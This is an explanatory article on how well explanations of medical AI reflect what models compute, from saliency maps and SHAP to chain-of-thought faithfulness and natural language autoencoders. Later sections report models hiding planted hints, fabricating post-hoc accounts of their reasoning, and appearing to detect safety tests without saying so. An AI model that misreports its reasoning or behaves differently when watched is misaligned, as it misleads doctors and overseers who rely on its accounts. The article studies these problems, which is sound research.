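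The comparison measures how well a map locates disease, not how well it describes the network. *MedicalPatchNet* gives the example of an enlarged heart. Radiologists tend to outline the entire heart, while heat maps typically highlight only the edges that helped the network most. Both are reasonable, but they overlap poorly. A map that overlaps well can also misrepresent how the network works. If a network detects fractures from the side marker, a radiologist would prefer a map that highlights the bones, but the map that highlights the marker would describe the network accurately.

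Researchers can also test a map against the network. In *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging*, they showed the network only the parts of a chest X-ray that a map ranked highest, then gradually added more and tracked its prediction. If the map finds the important parts, a small fraction of the image should be enough to restore the original prediction. The best method, a version of integrated gradients, scored 0.735, while randomly chosen parts scored 0.683 and Grad-CAM scored 0.594. Grad-CAM's maps had looked more focused to the researchers than the best method's maps.

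The researchers warn against relying too much on this measure, with good reason. An X-ray with most of its content missing is unlike anything in the training data, and a random selection at least includes parts from across the image. Even so, Grad-CAM matched the radiologists most closely in one test and did worse than random selection in another, so agreement with doctors is a poor guide to whether a map shows what the network relies on.

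### What the scores cannot tell anyone

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that part of the problem has no technical fix. Their main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between this patient's output and the average output. It is linear if features that don't interact each get the score they would get on their own.

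The theorem concerns how a model behaves for inputs close to a particular patient's, such as whether a slightly higher blood pressure would raise the risk score. For any reasonably flexible class of models, including ordinary neural networks, no rule based only on the feature's score can guarantee a better answer than random guessing. In the paper's terms, specificity is at most 1 minus sensitivity. For example, if a rule detects a dependence at least 80% of the time in every model that has it, the rule will also give false alarms at least 80% of the time, or arbitrarily close to that, on some models without it.

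A model with one feature, systolic blood pressure, shows why. Suppose it gives a risk of 5% at 120, 10% at 140 and 20% at 160, and the average risk among patients is 10%. A patient at 140 has exactly the average risk, so by completeness the score for blood pressure must be 0. Yet lowering the pressure to 120 would halve the model's output. The score is also 0 in a second model that gives everybody a risk of 10%, where blood pressure makes no difference. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs always exist. Whatever a model does near the patient, one can change its outputs for very different patients until the score takes any chosen value.

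Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers interpreted Shapley values near zero as evidence that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's survival result. The example above shows that this conclusion does not follow from such values.

To see how often real networks behave like the theorem's worst case, the team trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They tested whether someone could tell from the scores if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tables, but on images every method was comparable to guessing. None of the datasets came from patients. The team also treated each pixel in an image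 as a feature, while a radiologist would usually ask about a region, so the image results may be too pessimistic for medical use.

Their alternative is to test the model directly by changing the input many times and recording the output. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a model's dependence on a ten-pixel watermark over 90% of the time, with no false alarms, provided the output can't change too abruptly. A computer can easily do this for one well-defined question, but it becomes much harder as the number of features grows.

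When two features carry nearly the same information, such as weight and waist size, retraining a model on the same data with a different random seed can reverse which one ranks as more important. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that no ranking of such features can match every trained model, stay the same after retraining and also avoid ties. If some equally good models rely more on weight and others on waist size, a fixed ranking without ties must contradict one group. The rankings were unstable in 68% of the 77 public datasets the researchers surveyed.

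Each ranking can be correct for its own model, so the disagreement is not an error in SHAP. But when a hospital updates its software, a patient's predicted risk could stay the same while the main factor in the explanation changes. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the scores from at least 25 models, which brings reversals below 1% but leaves some features tied. The average also describes a group of models, and the hospital may be using only one of them.

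### From where to what

Even a heat map that marks the right place doesn't show what the network detected there. If the edge of the heart lights up on a chest X-ray, the network may have responded to the size of the heart, a blurred border, a pacemaker wire or the exposure of the image. Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021 that the highlighted area contains both useful and irrelevant information, and that doctors have to guess which the model used.

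A bright spot in a plainly wrong place, such as on the side marker in the COVID-19 networks' heat maps, can be enough by itself to give good evidence of a shortcut. If the spot is on the lungs, that is much weaker evidence that the network recognises pneumonia.

Skin lesions show the difficulty because their darkness, number of colours and pigment pattern all occupy the same place. Su-In Lee, a computer scientist who worked on the COVID-19 study, says in the Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024) that heat maps are sufficient for many purposes but unsuited to dermatology. Her team instead used counterfactual images, which show how a photograph would have to differ to change the classifier's output.

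In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues trained a second network, the generator, to alter photographs of skin lesions. Each altered photograph had to look real and get the required score from the classifier. The generator also had to be able to turn it back into something close to the original, which discouraged unnecessary changes. From each photograph, the generator made one version that the classifier rated benign and one that it rated malignant. Two dermatologists independently compared the pairs, thousands in all, without knowing which version was which, and described in their own words any difference they noticed.

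The team studied five classifiers, two of them from smartphone apps. The most common difference within a pair of images was a darker lesion, usually in the malignant version, which agrees with what dermatologists look for. But the pairs also differed in the hair, texture and pinkness of the surrounding skin, which dermatologists don't normally use to diagnose melanoma. Scanoma, one of the apps, agreed most often with the dermatologists about which version looked malignant, although other classifiers in the study were more accurate.

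DeGrave and colleagues then tested one of these findings by shifting the colour of 20,260 images. A classifier called DeepDerm scored pinker images as more benign, while Scanoma scored them as more malignant, as the counterfactual pairs had suggested. The largest average change was 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. This test provides much stronger evidence than a heat map, but the team could run it only for colour, because no reliable tool can change other features, such as the pattern of pigment, in isolation.

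Counterfactual images can also fail to separate one property from another. When the malignant version had darker surrounding skin, the team couldn't tell whether the classifier had responded to skin tone or to lighting. And because dermatologists describe the images in the final step, the method can miss a pattern that they overlook or have no words for.

*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models* partly addresses this. Its program varies one learned attribute at a time, and a panel of experts from several fields then suggests what the attribute might be, which could be something new to medicine. The images have also improved. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, ophthalmologists judged altered retinal images to be realistic, which makes the changes easier to interpret. But a realistic image can still contain changes that had no effect on the classifier, so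 DeGrave's team modified their generator to prevent such changes.

### Explanations with a guarantee

An abductive explanation is a minimal set of a patient's feature values that guarantees the model's decision, whatever the patient's other values are. Suppose the models in the table recommend a scan when the risk is 30% or more. In model 1, the explanation is "A and B", because neither finding is enough alone. In model 2, "A" is an explanation by itself, and so is "B". Abductive explanations therefore distinguish two models that SHAP could not. If the threshold were 50%, though, both models would recommend a scan only when both findings were present, and their explanations would be identical.

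To find such a set, a program starts with all the patient's features and removes one. It then searches for any possible patient who matches the remaining features but gets a different decision. If it finds one, it puts the feature back. Otherwise, it leaves the feature out. Once the program has tried every feature, removing any of the remaining ones would break the guarantee. Trying the features in a different order can produce a different, equally valid explanation.

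Sonna and Grastien (2026), in *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning*, used the method to test whether models diagnose patients for the reasons a doctor would. They looked for combinations of features that always went with a positive label in the training data, and treated these as sufficient grounds for a diagnosis. In the breast cancer data, every model correctly classified all 180 cases that had such a combination. But under a strict standard that allows no alternative explanation, even the best model relied on the combination in only about 14% of those cases. In the heart disease data, the models failed this standard in 6% to 14% of cases.

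The medical meaning of the breast cancer result is doubtful because the labels appear to be reversed. Sonna and Grastien count 357 of the 569 tumours as positive, but 357 is the number of benign tumours in this widely used collection. They also list a smooth outline as a sign of cancer, when it usually suggests a benign tumour. The guarantee covers only what the model does, so it holds even for a model trained on reversed labels.

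The method also needs features that mean something to a doctor. Sonna and Grastien turned every measurement into a yes-or-no value and used small models. With 13 such features, there are 8,192 possible patients, but an image has far more possible versions. Even if a program could finish the search, the result might be a list of several thousand pixels, and the doctor would still have to work out what they show.

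### Is an approximate explanation worth having?

In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, published in *Science* in 2021, Babic, Gerke and colleagues argued against requiring explanations for medical AI. A typical post-hoc explanation comes from a second, simpler model fitted to the outputs of the first, which it can only approximate. Babic and colleagues call the result "ersatz understanding", because users believe they understand the model better when they may not. A change of a few pixels can also produce a very different explanation. After a mistake, an investigator who relies on an approximate explanation may look for the cause in the wrong place.

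They would rather regulators ask for clinical trials, as they do for drugs that many doctors prescribe without knowing how they work. They make an exception for decisions such as who gets a scarce dialysis machine, where fairness may justify using a less accurate model that people can understand. They also see some value in post-hoc explanations as a source of hypotheses, which is how Delavari and colleagues used their heat maps of the retina.

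In the *Hastings Center Report* paper *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) accept that these explanations don't reproduce a model's reasoning. But they argue that the explanations can still give doctors a functional understanding of the model, make doctors and AI more accurate together, and help doctors justify their decisions. Experiments with doctors can test whether the explanations improve accuracy. The other two benefits depend more on what kind of explanation the doctor gets.

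Functional understanding means knowing how a system behaves without knowing how it works inside, as a driver knows that a car takes longer to stop on a wet road. The study of skin classifiers provides this kind of knowledge. A dermatologist who learns that Scanoma rates pinker photographs as more malignant can retake the picture in better light. So Babic and colleagues set the standard too high if they expect every useful explanation to show how the system works inside.

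But functional understanding still has to be correct. A doctor who has it should know how the output would change if a finding changed. The results of Bilodeau and colleagues show that doctors can't reliably learn this from SHAP scores, which is a serious problem for the defence. Babic and colleagues themselves suggest a better approach, letting users change the inputs and see the new output. With the models in the table, a doctor who removed finding A would immediately see 10%, 40% or 70%, depending on the model.

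The sources disagree about justification. *Data over dialogue* (2025) argues that research on explainable medical AI has neglected justification by concentrating on explanation. Hatherley and colleagues think explanations can help provide justification, and in some cases they clearly can. If a heat map draws a radiologist's attention to a small nodule she had missed, she can cite the nodule to justify a biopsy, even if the network responded to something else. This works only when she can see something relevant in the image herself. An ophthalmologist who follows a heat map to the fovea and finds that it looks normal has gained no reason to believe or doubt the network.

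## When an AI explains itself in words, does it report its own reasoning?

Sometimes it does, but readers can seldom tell from the text alone. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can give a doctor reasons in full sentences, and many researchers take these replies at face value. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) examined 42 medical AI papers and found that 16 treated a model's written reasoning as a way to interpret the model. Yet training can produce convincing explanations without teaching a model to describe its own calculation. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an organisation that works on the safety of advanced AI, described the underlying problem in 2021.

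### Two reporters with the same training score

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes the camera footage and a planned series of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. Suppose a plan would let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. To predict the footage correctly, the predictor must represent the theft somewhere in its calculation, but the owner sees only a diamond. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting an AI to state facts like the theft, which its predictions depend on but its output doesn't show.

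Christiano and colleagues assume for simplicity that the predictor and the owner both use a Bayes net, a network of variables in which arrows show which variables affect the probabilities of others. The two networks have different variables. The owner has one for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in the thief's bag". The predictor might have one for every point in the room, recording what is there. *ARC's first technical report* describes the core difficulty as learning how to map one model of the world onto the other.

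The developers add a second part, the reporter, which reads the predictor's variables and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" They can train it only on cases where people are confident of the answer, and they hope it will also answer the harder ones correctly. Two very different reporters would do well in this training:

- The **direct translator** converts the predictor's variables into human ones. It searches the points in the room for the diamond, sets the "location" variable to match, and answers from that.
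- The **human simulator** takes only the footage and the actions, works out what a person would conclude from them, and gives that as its answer.

Both reporters give the same answers where people are right, but the simulator scores higher in training because it also reproduces people's mistakes. If 200 of 10,000 labels are mistaken, a perfect translator matches 9,800 labels and a perfect simulator matches all 10,000.

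A hypothetical clinical case shows how the two kinds of reporter can give different answers. A hospital has a model that predicts a patient's next chest scan from the current one. Its developers train a reporter on scans that radiologists could label with confidence, so either kind would learn to answer "tumour" for obvious tumours and "scar" for obvious scars. Then a patient arrives with a shadow that any radiologist would call a scar. It is actually a tumour that grows too slowly to look different on the next scan, but it will slightly change the fine texture of the image. The predictor forecasts that change, and one of its variables has the value it takes for tumours. When the doctor asks whether the shadow is cancer, the direct translator answers yes. The human simulator answers no, as a radiologist would, and could add a convincing paragraph about smooth edges, so the doctor doesn't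 learn what the predictor detected.

In medicine, unlike in the vault example, a biopsy can show whether a shadow was cancer. Training on cases where the biopsy contradicted the radiologists would penalize a human simulator, which reports what people would conclude, and Christiano and colleagues agree that labels based on the truth would help. But a biopsy doesn't show why a model gave its answer. Developers who train a model to explain itself usually have no correct explanation to compare with, so they rely on people's opinions of what a good one looks like.

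One proposed remedy is to penalise complicated reporters. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think, while a direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary between the predictor's variables and a person's. This remedy can fail when the predictor is very large. Suppose it takes 10 million numbers to describe how radiologists reason. If the dictionary for a small predictor takes 1 million, the penalty favours the translator. But a much larger predictor might use variables so remote from a radiologist's concepts that the dictionary takes 50 million, and the penalty would then favour the simulator.

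The Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for better ideas in early 2022 and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* describes counterexamples to the main families of proposals. These counterexamples show only that training could produce a human simulator, and experiments are needed to find out what real models do. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works even in the worst case, though they find it plausible at first sight that translating is the most natural way for a reporter to answer.

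### What a language model computes and what it writes

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) compares the explanations given by Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, directly with its internal reasoning. Anthropic's researchers built an approximate copy of the model out of 30 million features, most of them easier to interpret than the original neurons. They traced which features led to an answer, then suppressed some of them in the original model to check that the answer changed as expected.

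Researchers asked a language model for 36 + 59 and traced its calculation, which ran along two parallel paths. One estimated that the sum was about 92. The other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ended in 5. Together they gave 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. The trace showed the same two paths, not the carrying method taught in schools.

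Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, but it learned to add through adjustments to its weights, which nobody wrote down. Its reply was therefore much like a human simulator's. In the vault example, the predictor does represent the theft, so a good reporter could translate it. Claude, however, seems to be unaware of its own method, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), so there may have been nothing to translate.

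That explanation came after the answer. Many current models write out their reasoning first, in a text known as a chain of thought, and use it as they continue. The text can therefore influence the answer, but it won't necessarily do so. In two problems the researchers gave Claude, its written working would have looked orderly to a reader. The first required the square root of 0.64, and the trace showed Claude working out the root of 64, as its written steps implied. The second required the cosine of 23,423, which Claude could not easily calculate, multiplied by 5. The researchers added that someone had already worked out the final answer as 4. Claude divided 4 by 5 and presented the result, 0.8, as the cosine. When they suggested a different final answer, its reasoning led to that one instead.

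Lindsey and colleagues also tested the model on a medical case. A woman who was 30 weeks pregnant had severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. Given the task of picking one further symptom to check, the model chose visual disturbances. It wrote that the case suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The trace matched this explanation, as features for pregnancy and blood pressure had activated features for preeclampsia, although the word was not in the question. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model chose loss of appetite instead, which would fit a gallbladder problem.

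This was a textbook case, and the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. In a harder case, the model suggested asking a breathless man with swollen ankles about chest pain. Its written reasons were sensible, but the researchers couldn't tell from the trace whether it had compared the possible diagnoses. Tracing even a short prompt takes a few hours of human work, and some researchers try to avoid this work by generating text directly from the model's activations.

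### Hints that change the answer

A simpler test needs no access to a model's activations. Researchers ask a question with and without a hint, keep the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer, and count how often its written reasoning mentions the hint. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces the approach to Miles Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 gave models prompts with misleading patterns, such as answers suggested by a supposed expert. The models followed the patterns but gave other reasons for their answers. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested models trained to reason at length, using six types of hint. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

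Young repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, almost twice the earlier figure, so a single percentage is a poor measure of a model. The scoring explains part of the variation. In other work, Young applied three automatic scoring methods to the same 10,276 answers and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

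Which text the user reads also matters. Reasoning models produce a long working text and then a short answer. By a simple keyword count, about 87.5% of the working texts mentioned the hint, but only about 28.6% of the answers did. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) uses the same data to compare models on how often the working text mentioned the hint but the answer did not. This happened in 92.5% of cases for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the model with the best score in Young's test. A doctor who read only its answers would rarely learn about the hint. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that users often see just a summary of the working text or a label such as "evaluating", and worry that readers will trust it anyway.

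*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions, each with an added line that named one option as correct. When this hint was wrong, the models still chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude mentioned the hint 51% of the time, while the other two almost never did. It is not very surprising that the models followed the hint, since the prompt stated it as a fact and they are built to follow instructions. Their failure to mention the hint is more serious, because if a referral letter names the wrong disease and the model goes along with it, the doctor needs to know that the diagnosis came from the letter.

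Newer models may follow hints less. Anthropic's reports on its models, quoted in *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, state that Claude Opus 4 used hints much less than its predecessors, which left the test with less to measure. But in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot found that all 11 models in a more recent comparison still followed simple hints without saying so. The effect was largest in GPT-5.5, which chose the hinted option without mentioning the hint 38 percentage points more often than it chose the same option when given no hint. The problem also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that models justify contradictory answers to mirrored versions of an ordinary question.

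Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that an explanation that omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. A network does many things in parallel, and an explanation in words has to leave most of them out. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. The objection is reasonable, since an explanation can describe real steps and still omit one. But it is less reassuring for a doctor, because the hint test counts only cases in which the omitted hint changed the answer.

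### Do the written steps matter in medical questions?

Afolabi and colleagues also tested whether models needed the evidence they cited. Each step of a model's reasoning had to quote a few words from the question. The researchers blanked out one quotation at a time and asked again, which changed the answer for only about 10% of the steps. Removing evidence also corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it made right answers wrong, which the researchers read as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. However, that second result is based on very few questions. ChatGPT initially got 92 of the 100 right, so its correction rate is based on the other eight.

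The 10% figure is also ambiguous because the test shares a weakness with occlusion maps. If a patient has fever, a cough and a shadow on the X-ray, a sound diagnosis of pneumonia can stay the same when any one of them is removed.

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) edited medical exam questions by reversing a severity, negating a finding or altering the patient's age or sex. They then checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned the new detail and whether its answer changed. In 72.9% of cases, neither happened. One question asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, and Llama-3.1-8B correctly chose acetazolamide. When the researchers changed "acute" to "chronic", the model still wrote about acute mountain sickness and gave the same answer.

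Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so keeping the same answer was often right. Leaving the edit out of the explanation is also sometimes acceptable, since good reasoning need not mention a change in the patient's age that makes no difference. The mountain sickness example is worse than an omission because the model described a different question from the one it was given.

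Two further tests in the study avoid this difficulty. In one, Xu and colleagues corrupted the written reasoning and let the model continue from it, and accuracy typically stayed the same. In the other, they stopped asking for step-by-step reasoning, and accuracy did not fall. These models could evidently answer the questions without the written reasoning. Most of the 14 models were small, with 7 to 14 billion weights, and the researchers could not read the reasoning of the three commercial ones.

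### When the answer depends on the reasoning

Exam questions may be a poor test of whether reasoning helps a model, because a model trained on medical textbooks can often recall the answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) found that on 150 medical exam questions, correct answers often came with less faithful explanations than incorrect ones. Recall could also explain this odd result, since a model that already had the answer would not need the steps in its explanation.

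In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the chain of thought to a scratchpad that helps with tasks needing memory or planning and can be informative without recording every step. A person can add 6 and 9 without paper but will probably need it to multiply two five-digit numbers, and then the paper shows a good deal about how they got the answer. This fits Dhoot's results, in which the models often followed simple hints without saying so, but followed hints that required some calculation hardly more often than chance would predict.

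Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested whether a model's answers depend more on its written reasoning when problems are harder. They took problems that a model had solved correctly, planted an error in one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. If the answer depends on the written reasoning, the error should carry through to it. With Gemma-2-9B, this happened in 3.9% of school mathematics problems, 22.3% of general knowledge questions and 40.9% of hard reasoning puzzles. The kinds of planted error differed between these sets, so Jia and Mu also compared the same kind of error at different levels of difficulty. An altered number or operation carried through about 16 times as often in hard multi-step arithmetic as in the school problems.

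A hint, like an easy question, can make the written steps matter less to the model's answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) estimates how much each written step changes the model's chance of reaching its final answer. Without a hint, most responses contained at least one step that made a lasting difference. When a hint suggested an answer, the model chose that answer 95% of the time, and most responses contained no such step.

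Difficulty depends on the model. A stronger model may need no written steps for a diagnosis that a small model has to work out in writing, so the reasoning about routine cases could become less informative as models improve. Jia and Mu also point out that when the reasoning does affect the answer, an early mistake can make the answer wrong. Their test shows only that the text influences the answer, and the text could do so while still omitting whatever led the model to write it.

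### Can the explanation predict what the model will do?

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, judge explanations by whether they help someone predict the model's behaviour. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, short descriptions of real cases, among them patients with possible heart disease or diabetes. Each model gave an answer and an explanation. Five other models then had to predict its answer for a similar case that differed in one or two details, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

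gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 84%, for example, the gain is 0.04 / 0.20, or 20%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations also help human readers predict a model's behavior.

Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The replacements helped less than the originals, even when the other model was stronger. This is some of the best evidence that models do more than simulate people when they explain themselves. If an explanation contained only what a sensible person would say in support of the answer, it should hardly matter which model wrote it.

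Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued, and explained that with equal numbers it would avoid taking action. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, even though the numbers were still equal.

An explanation can also predict an AI's answer correctly and still misdescribe how the AI calculated it. "I carried the 1" correctly predicts that Claude will answer 95, because both methods give the right sum. The prediction would fail only where the two methods give different answers, for instance if the rough estimate were too far off. Reliable predictions may still be enough for functional understanding, and a doctor can test them by changing the inputs, as Babic and colleagues suggest. With a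 language model, she should do this in a new conversation so that the earlier explanation can't influence the answer.

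## Can a model's internal states be translated directly into text?

In May 2026 Anthropic's researchers published the natural language autoencoder, a method that turns a single activation of a language model into a few sentences of English. The sentences usually get the general subject right, but many of the details are invented, and a reader can't tell from the text alone which parts to believe. The method also requires a model that already has language, so researchers can't apply it directly to a network like EchoNext.

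### A round trip through English

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it from the compressed version. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) use English text as the compressed version. They start with two copies of the language model they want to study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation from the original model and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces an activation. If the reconstructed activation is close to the original, the description must have carried a good deal of information about it.

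Language models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and convert each token into a list of numbers. The researchers give the verbaliser a fixed prompt that asks it to describe an activation, and they insert the activation in place of one token's numbers. The reconstructor runs only up to the layer the activation came from, which was about two-thirds of the way through the model in the main tests. A learned adjustment then turns its output into an estimate of the original activation.

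Training reduces the average squared distance between the original and the guess:

L = E[ ‖h − AR(z)‖² ]

Here h is the original activation scaled to length 1, z is its description, AR(z) is the activation the reconstructor produces from z, and E is the average over many activations and descriptions. The reconstructor is trained in the usual way to reduce its errors. The verbaliser learns by trial and error, as training makes descriptions that lead to small errors more likely.

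The size of L depends on how much activations vary in the first place, so the researchers report the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / E[ ‖h − h̄‖² ]

The term h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Suppose guessing the average gives a squared error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's is 0.15. The FVE is then 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.7, which means that the reconstructor's squared error is 70% lower than guessing the average would give, not that 70% of the sentences in the descriptions are true.

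An ordinary copy of a language model has not been trained on activations in place of words, and it writes nonsense when given one. The researchers therefore began with a supervised stage. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 many snippets of text, asked it what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each, and trained both copies on its guesses. This produced an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Nothing in L requires the text to be readable, so the researchers added a penalty for drifting too far from the verbaliser's initial style.

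### Rhymes, Russian and safety tests

In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the descriptions mentioned a rabbit. To check whether this plan affected the rhyme, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then rhymed on "mouse" or "house" instead, though some of the new lines made little sense.

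Adding "mouse" to an activation might make the word "mouse" more likely whether or not the model had a plan. A second experiment avoids this problem. Under the model's instructions, even numbers earned a reward, and the model almost always gave an even number when a user asked for an odd one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and used the difference in the same way, and odd answers became much more common. However, small changes to the prompt could alter the model's behaviour.

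Descriptions can also suggest where to look for a fault. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian well before the model began its answer, as if the model had classified the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but not the answer.

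The most prominent use of these translations is in safety testing, where a model may behave well only because it suspects a test. For each conversation, the team described the activations at 50 random tokens and counted the conversation as "aware" if any description referred to a test. Only 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions were counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing tests. The rate exceeded 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its own words. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) puts the rate at 26% of problems on one well-known coding benchmark and below 1% in real conversations with users. Making the test prompts look more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged.

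### Invented details, garbled text and cost

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions contain many false statements. When the original text was about Korean historical records, for example, one description referred to a specific chronicle that the text never mentioned. The rate of false statements stayed roughly the same during training, even as reconstruction improved. Broad themes were right more often than details, and a statement was more likely to be true if it appeared at several neighbouring tokens. The team therefore reads descriptions for their themes and checks important findings with other methods.

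In some early runs without the supervised stage, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising. Training had evidently produced a code that the reconstructor could use but people could not read. To check the finished versions for a subtler code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

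The method also requires a lot of computation. Raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 for Gemma-3-27B, a medium-sized open model, took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token becomes impractical for texts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### Does a good reconstruction make the text true?

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description can be good enough to reconstruct an activation from without correctly explaining what the activation does. They imagine a description that says an activation occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part identifies the activation, and the second explains what it does. If the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from the first part alone,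 deleting the second would not change the score. Replacing the second part with a false explanation, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would affect the score only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstruction. They compare this to a witness who can describe a suspect well enough for the police to pick him out, but doesn't know what he did.

There is some evidence that the truth of a description affects the reconstruction. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single statements from descriptions, deleting a true one worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. But the effect was noisy, and deleting false statements related to the topic also did more damage than deleting unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld conclude that descriptions score better for being close to the subject. They also point out that all the deleted statements were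 about the text the model had read, and none were about what the model was doing with it.

They accept that the edited descriptions changed the model's behaviour, but this evidence comes from intervening on the model, not from the reconstruction score. They think even the supporting experiments leave open whether the model is aware of being tested. A state that only registers artificial wording or a benchmark's format would also appear less often in realistic prompts. The experiments show that something in the model distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but "the model believes it is being tested" is only one possible description of it.

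*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a verbaliser's words mean what a reader thinks they mean. Suppose a verbaliser starts writing "tumour" wherever it would have written "scar", and vice versa. If the reconstructor swaps the two words back before reading, the reconstructions and the FVE stay the same, but a doctor who read the text would get the wrong diagnosis. The same holds for any consistent exchange of texts. The proof doesn't show that training produces such swaps, and starting from ordinary English makes wholesale ones unlikely.

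*How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) tested what happens when training starts from falsehoods. Zhang and Turner repeated the supervised stage on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, but asked Claude for guesses that were related to the text and completely false. The resulting autoencoder reached an FVE of 0.68, close to the normal autoencoder's 0.70, but Claude judged only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal one. Even the normal autoencoder's share had fallen from 21% during the main training.

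The researchers offer two reasons why false text could work so well. Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the snippet correctly, and the part of a description about the last word carries most of the information. The false statements were also related to the real subject, so the reconstructor could learn what they tended to go with. Training did remove text unrelated to the activation. When the researchers added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every initial guess, it disappeared from the descriptions within 100 rounds.

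Qwen2.5-7B is an old model, and Zhang and Turner used a small training set. The descriptions for Claude Opus 4.6 were considerably better, with 64% of claims about themes judged plausible, 28% of those about named people or things, and 24% of those about details. But the Opus autoencoder had an FVE of 0.61, lower than either of Zhang and Turner's versions, so the autoencoder with the higher FVE doesn't necessarily produce the more accurate descriptions.

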